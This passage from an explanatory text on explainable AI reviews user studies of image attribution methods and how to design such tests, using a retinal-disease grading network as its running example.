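The correlation between comparisons made by the same doctor matters a great deal, and the team won't know it beforehand. A small pilot can give a rough estimate. If each doctor makes fewer comparisons, a wrong estimate has less effect, but the study needs more doctors.

By the same calculation, if the correlation was 0.1, the 80 rankings in the ShapBPT study carry about as much information as 62 independent ones. A simple comparison of two methods would then have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a 60% preference. So the uncertain result against Grad-CAM is unsurprising, and it doesn't show that students liked the two methods equally.

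Testing the methods separately in two displays takes more doctors. If each doctor makes ten comparisons with heatmaps and ten with outlines, each display needs 369 comparisons, so the study needs 37 doctors instead of 29.

The formula accounts for repeated answers from one person but not for repeated use of one photograph. Many votes on four photographs could produce a precise result for those four that still doesn't apply well to the next patient. The team should show each doctor a different random set of eye photographs, as far as its collection allows.

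Comparing all four shortlisted methods would be much harder. They form six pairs, and a standard correction for six tests lowers the significance threshold from 5% to about 0.8%, so each pair would need about 300 independent comparisons. If each doctor spreads 20 comparisons evenly over the six pairs, the study needs about 111 doctors, and few teams could recruit that many ophthalmologists. The retinal team should first use its tests on the network to reduce the shortlist to two methods, then ask doctors to compare only those.

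## Whether attributions help people do a task

A preference vote can show the retinal team which of two methods doctors like better, but not whether either helps them grade an eye or notice a fault in the network. To test that, researchers give people a task with a measurable result and compare those who see attributions with those who don't.

### Which tasks benefit

In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 studies from 52 publications. Of these, 47 compared attributions with no explanation. Improved performance was reported in 26 of them, no effect in 33 and worse performance in 14. The counts overlap because a study could find a benefit in one condition and none in another. They don't show how large the effects were, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests.

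Much of the variation comes from the task. Among tasks about the classifier, such as predicting its answer or deciding whether it is biased, attributions helped most consistently with detecting bias. People who saw them were more likely to report that a classifier relied on an artefact in the data, and less likely to recommend a biased one for sale. Attributions also helped people learn how a classifier distinguished two very similar kinds of leaves. They did not help people understand why a classifier confused two similar species of fox, probably because the attribution maps looked almost the same whether the classifier was right or wrong.

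Other tasks are about the image itself, such as naming a bird or finding a tumour, and here attributions rarely helped. People don't need help to recognise everyday objects. When they estimated someone's age from a photograph, they could see where the wrinkles were but had difficulty knowing what they implied. Doctors usually classified medical images no better with attributions than without, and experts looking for mines in sonar images did no better either. The clearest exception was teaching. Learners who saw attributions as feedback while practising a difficult classification were more accurate in a later test.

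Müller explains this pattern by noting that an attribution shows where the classifier found its evidence but not how it interpreted that evidence, so it helps when people need to know where to look. This suggests that attributions are more likely to help people find microaneurysms, which are easy to overlook, than choose between grades 2 and 3, which also requires judging the lesions. Research on visual inspection has consistently found that correct highlights help people detect targets. The review couldn't check this for attributions, because the relevant studies didn't separate the benefit of the map from that of the classifier's answer.

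### Deciding whether the network is right

A doctor who uses the retinal network has to decide whether to accept its grade. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen studied a similar decision with 320 online participants in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. Each person saw a photograph, the label from a ResNet-34 and its confidence, and said whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training images with that label. One kind of heatmap came from a program that finds the most prominent object in a photograph without using the classifier.

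The photographs came either from ImageNet or only from its 120 dog breeds. The network had classified a third of them correctly and a third incorrectly. The rest were adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make the network fail. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
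| Confidence and extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Confidence and prominent-object map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and three similar images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with similar images than with Grad-CAM, and no better with Grad-CAM than with a map that ignored the network. On dogs, people did significantly worse with either similar images or extremal perturbation than with confidence alone. Few participants knew the breeds well enough to notice that the network was wrong.

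These figures depend heavily on the mix of photographs, because the network was wrong on two-thirds of them. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for ordinary photographs by weighting the easy and hard cases by how often they occur. For ImageNet, people reached 84.8% when shown only the network's confidence and up to 88.8% with a heatmap, compared with 80.8% for an automatic rule that accepted labels above a confidence threshold. For dogs, the automatic rule reached 81.1%, people with heatmaps did worse than the rule, and people with similar images reached 82.9%. Similar images were thus the best aid for dogs on ordinary photographs, although they were one of the worst on the original mix. This is probably because explanations generally made people accept more of the network's labels, which reduces accuracy when the network is usually wrong and can increase it when the network is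 usually right.

The retinal team could easily misread its own results for the same reason. Suppose a map raises doctors' accuracy by 4 percentage points when the network's grade is right and lowers it by 10 points when the grade is wrong. If the network is right for a share p of eyes, the overall change is

4p − 10(1 − p) = 14p − 10

The map lowers the score by 3 points in a test where half the grades are wrong and raises it by 2.6 points in a clinic where 90% are right. Neither figure shows the harm to patients whose grades are wrong, so the team should report results separately for patients with right and wrong grades, as well as the weighted total.

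According to Müller, attributions in the 2019 retinal grading study by Sayres, Taly and colleagues improved accuracy only for eyes that had the disease. The average accuracy over a sample with many diseased eyes would hide the overdiagnosis of healthy ones.

### Predicting what a classifier will do

A developer needs to know how the network will behave on new photographs. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants first studied 12 similar training images and the network's results on them, and half of the participants also saw LRP maps for those images.

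People with the maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, and people without them 55.1% (p = 0.045). The difference is less than one extra correct prediction per person over 14 photographs. The set contained six correct detections, four false detections and four misses, so always answering that the network would detect the animal would have been right for 10 of the 14 photographs (71%), better than either group did. Participants didn't know the mix, but the comparison shows how little they had learned about the network's mistakes.

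The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Among participants who saw maps, 84% of the features they thought the network was sensitive to were details a map could highlight, such as legs or a saddle, compared with 55% among those who saw no maps. People without maps more often mentioned the background and colour. A network can also depend on brightness or contrast, which have no single location, so an attribution may draw attention away from them.

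*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* describes a larger experiment with 1,150 online workers and three classification problems. In each of three sessions, people studied photographs along with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for new photographs. Some groups saw attribution maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test, so the maps could not reveal the answer and the test measured whether people had learned a rule they could apply. Each method's utility score compares its group with a group that studied the same material without maps. A score of 1.10 means the group with maps was 10% more accurate, averaged over the sessions.

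| Method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the husky and wolf problem, the network relied on the background instead of the animal. The plain gradient tied for last among the real methods on this problem but tied for first on leaves, possibly because snow and grass cover large areas that a coarse Grad-CAM map can mark clearly, while the differences between similar leaves may be finer. On the ImageNet photographs, half of which the network had misclassified, the plain gradient scored highest, but its score was 1.00, which means it made no difference.

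The paper calls SmoothGrad the most useful method, although Grad-CAM has a slightly higher average over the three problems (1.11 against 1.09). With about 30 people in each group, differences that small are weak evidence for ranking methods. The large differences between problems are more informative and suggest that a team should test methods on the kind of evidence its own network uses.

### When the method matters

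Müller's review includes 38 studies that used more than one version of a map. Attribution methods differed in their effect on performance in 18 of these studies and showed no difference in nine. The other 11 didn't make the comparison. In one bias-detection study, Grad-CAM helped people recognise that a classifier relied on an artefact, while people with integrated gradients did no better than chance. This is a concern for the retinal team, which favoured integrated gradients for its fine resolution. In a chess study, one kind of map helped experienced players choose moves, but two others made their choices worse because the maps highlighted too few or too many positions.

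The content of the image can also reverse the ranking of methods. Müller and colleagues showed people only the parts of a photograph that an attribution method ranked highest and asked them to identify its class. People did better with XRAI when a single object defined the class, and better with Grad-CAM for complex scenes. This test measures whether people can recognise the class from the visible parts, so a method could do well even if the network had used other parts of the image. The result is still a reason to include both isolated lesions and widespread disease in a test on retinal images.

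Much less is known about how the reader's expertise changes the result. In a realistic search for faults, AI experts relied on attributions more than less experienced people did. But expertise doesn't make every explanation useful. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated their experiment with 11 machine learning researchers, the six who saw similar images averaged 76.7% and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%. Those groups are too small to estimate the gap reliably.

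Researchers have also narrowed the evidence by choosing which methods to test based on how the maps looked, before measuring whether they helped. Nguyen and colleagues dropped the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because the maps looked too noisy to be useful. Alqaraawi and colleagues chose LRP over LIME partly because most of their pilot participants preferred it. These choices kept the studies manageable, but an unattractive map can still help people do a task, as the plain gradient's result on leaves shows.

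### Whether satisfaction, performance and metrics agree

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared all three kinds of evidence in one experiment. They analysed answers from 166 graduates in information or communication technology, each of whom saw maps from Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. The network was a ResNet-50, and the photographs came from 12 randomly chosen ImageNet classes.

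For each class, participants saw three photographs with their maps and estimated what percentage of the class the network would classify correctly. They then judged which of six more photographs it would get right. At the end, they rated their satisfaction with the explanations and their trust in the maps and the network. Kares and colleagues separately computed seven metrics for the maps.

The table gives the main results. The last five metrics measure faithfulness, robustness, complexity and how much of the attribution falls inside a box drawn around the object.

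| Measure | Better value | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | Higher | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps, from 1 to 5 | Higher | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points | Lower | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements of single photographs | Lower | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion | Higher | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
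| Deletion | Lower | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Monotonicity | Higher | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Average sensitivity | Lower | 0.91 | 1.67 | 0.90 |
| Entropy | Lower | 10.5 | 9.3 | 10.1 |
| Sparseness | Disputed | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Share of attribution inside the box | Higher | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The three kinds of evidence support different conclusions about the methods. Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the methods. Grad-CAM led to significantly better estimates of accuracy than the other two methods, and to fewer wrong judgements than LIME. Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of the seven metrics.

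Guided Backpropagation probably scored best on five metrics. Kares and colleagues treat a low Sparseness value as a sign of a concise map, but the usual Gini-based version rises as a map becomes more concentrated. With that reading, Sparseness ranks the three methods in the same order as entropy, with Guided Backpropagation first. This correction slightly increases the conflict between the metrics and people's performance.

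Grad-CAM's advantage in performance is less certain than the p-values suggest, because the display also differed between methods. Participants saw Grad-CAM over a clearly visible photograph, LIME over a faint one and Guided Backpropagation with no photograph behind it. The original photographs appeared above the maps in every group, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The experiment also had no group without maps, so it can't show that any of the three methods helped.

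Participants' confidence is another reason not to rely on opinions. After the instructions and two practice rounds, 96% agreed that they understood well how to evaluate a classifier with the maps. Participants then misjudged 37% to 40% of the photographs, compared with the roughly 50% they would have misjudged by guessing.

Kares and colleagues suggest that Guided Backpropagation may suit regulatory audits, where faithfulness matters most, although they call the evidence inconclusive. Auditors have reason to be wary of this advice, because the method did poorly in the scrambling tests and does not distinguish well between classes.

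A team also cannot use the metrics to predict performance and skip the user study. Kares and colleagues tested whether people estimated the network's accuracy better for classes whose maps had better metric values. The relationship was statistically significant for 12 of the 21 combinations of metric and method, but in seven of those 12, better values went with worse estimates. Two of the seven involve Sparseness and would match the expected direction if a high value counted as better. The analysis accounted for differences between people but not between classes, so with only 12 classes, a few unusual ones could have produced much of the pattern.

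Two other studies support the same conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues compared three localisation scores, which measure how well a heatmap matches a box around the object, with how often people correctly judged the classifier's label. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, so the score explained about 5% of the variation in people's accuracy between images. For Grad-CAM on dog images and extremal perturbation on both image sets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. Only a few people judged each image, so the accuracy figures are noisy and would understate any real correlation, but the scores are still clearly no substitute for a user test. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* also found that none of the faithfulness metrics predicted when a method would help people. The visual complexity of the maps was a better predictor of when they would fail to help.

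Evidence is mixed on whether people perform better with the maps they prefer. In a small study that Kares and colleagues cite, people preferred Grad-CAM to LIME but were about equally accurate with both. Müller reports a study on answering questions about images in which maps that people rated highly improved performance and maps they rated poorly reduced it. But in another study, well-placed and easily interpreted maps made people agree with the classifier whether or not it was right. An appealing map can therefore help people use correct evidence or lead them to accept a mistake, and its rating doesn't show which. Preference is a reasonable way to choose between two methods that perform equally well, since doctors may ignore a display they dislike.

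### The dispute over usefulness

Critics such as Casper and colleagues, who planted trojans to test attribution methods, argue that attributions show even developers little that they couldn't learn by inspecting test examples. If a network uses the camera notch, for instance, a developer might discover this by comparing the eye images it misclassifies.

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) appears to support the critics. Its 43 participants had machine learning experience and were recruited for two tasks. In the model selection task, they compared two networks meant to detect buses and trains, one of which had been trained on mislabelled images of cars, vans and trucks. Most questions asked which network was more likely to classify a photograph correctly. In the counterfactual task, they predicted whether blurring part of a photograph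 would change a network's answer.

Participants saw no map, a SmoothGrad map, a Grad-CAM map or an "oracle" map. The researchers drew the oracle maps using simple rules designed to reveal the correct answer, so these maps should help about as much as highlighting can. Some groups saw maps only during training, and others also saw them during the test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

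| Maps shown | Model selection | Counterfactual task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 56.9 |
| SmoothGrad, training only | 80.0 | 65.3 |
| Grad-CAM, training only | 68.6 | 63.1 |
| Oracle, training only | 72.2 | 54.2 |
| SmoothGrad, training and test | 48.9 | 63.3 |
| Grad-CAM, training and test | 66.7 | 58.3 |
| Oracle, training and test | 75.6 | 68.1 |

After a correction for multiple comparisons, none of the groups with maps differed significantly from the group without them. But each group had only about six people. The published margins match a calculation that treats a group's 90 answers in the selection task as independent. Even if those answers were independent, the experiment could reliably detect only an improvement of roughly 20 percentage points or more. It therefore can't rule out a useful benefit, as Im and colleagues partly acknowledge by listing the small sample as a major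 limitation.

In the counterfactual task, the network's negative answers did not change when the image was blurred. Five of the six participants without maps mentioned this pattern in writing, but only three of the 24 who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps did. Some of those with Grad-CAM maps instead wrote elaborate theories about viewing angles or streaks of colour. The maps may have drawn their attention to single images and away from a simple pattern that held across all the images.

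The husky and wolf experiment in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* is the best evidence against the critics. Its comparison group did what the critics recommend and inspected the same photographs and the network's answers without maps. By the third session, this group correctly predicted 62.9% of the network's answers, while people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1%. A map that ignored the network gave no such benefit, so highlighting alone can't explain the difference. People must have learned something about the network from the Grad-CAM maps that they did not easily learn from the examples.

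This reply covers faults with a clear location, such as reliance on snow. Müller reports much weaker results for other faults. Attributions helped people judge a network that had learned a misleading association, but not one with wrong training labels or partly reset weights. In another experiment, people could not always tell from the maps whether a network relied on the picture or on a caption inside it. Professional developers said in interviews that attributions helped them form and test ideas about a network's faults. But some stopped looking once they found an apparent problem in a few examples.

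Other explanations may also serve people better. In 19 of the 25 studies that made the comparison, attributions did worse than another type of explanation or an extended version of the map. Many of those studies were meant to demonstrate a new method, so the count probably exaggerates the gap. Still, every study that added information about what the network recognised in the highlighted areas, such as similar image patches, found that the combination did better than the map alone.

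The critics are therefore largely right that attributions rarely provide a reliable benefit to people classifying images, but they are too pessimistic about using attributions to find faults that occupy a particular part of the image. For the retinal team, attributions are more likely to help the developer look for the camera notch than to help the doctor choose a grade.

### Which user test to run

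A user test should reproduce the decision the attribution is meant to improve. The comparison group should have everything people would normally have without the attribution. The table applies both rules to three uses of the retinal network.

| Use | Task | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Developers study examples, then predict the network's grades for new eyes without seeing maps | The same examples and grades without maps, and with edge-detector maps | Correct predictions, separately for eyes with and without the suspected cue |
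| Decision support | Doctors grade eyes with the network's help | The network's grade and confidence without a map, and with similar graded eyes | Accuracy, separately for right and wrong grades and for healthy and diseased eyes |
| Audit | Auditors approve or reject several networks, some with planted faults | The same records and test results without maps | Faulty networks rejected and sound networks approved |

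For debugging, the team can use the network it trained with a planted mark. Developers should not know that the mark exists, because looking for a known fault is much easier than discovering one. If developers who saw maps predict the network's grades better than those who saw only examples, the maps have added useful information. The developers should then confirm the fault by removing the mark from some photographs and adding it to others.

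For decision support, the team should also measure how long each grade takes and compare doctors using the network with the network alone. In most of the studies Müller reviewed, people with attributions did no better than the classifier alone. A map that makes doctors agree with the network more often helps them only if they also reject the network's wrong grades. If images of similar eyes with known grades work better than a map, the team should show those instead, even if doctors find the map more attractive.

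An audit test needs sound networks as well as faulty ones, because attributions can make people more suspicious without making them more accurate. Suppose auditors examine ten faulty and ten sound networks. Without maps, they reject five faulty networks and two sound ones. With maps, they reject eight faulty networks and five sound ones. They make 13 correct decisions out of 20 in both cases, but a test with only faulty networks would have shown accuracy rising from 50% to 80%. The auditors should use only methods that have passed the technical tests, since people can also reach the right decision from a map that doesn't reflect the network.
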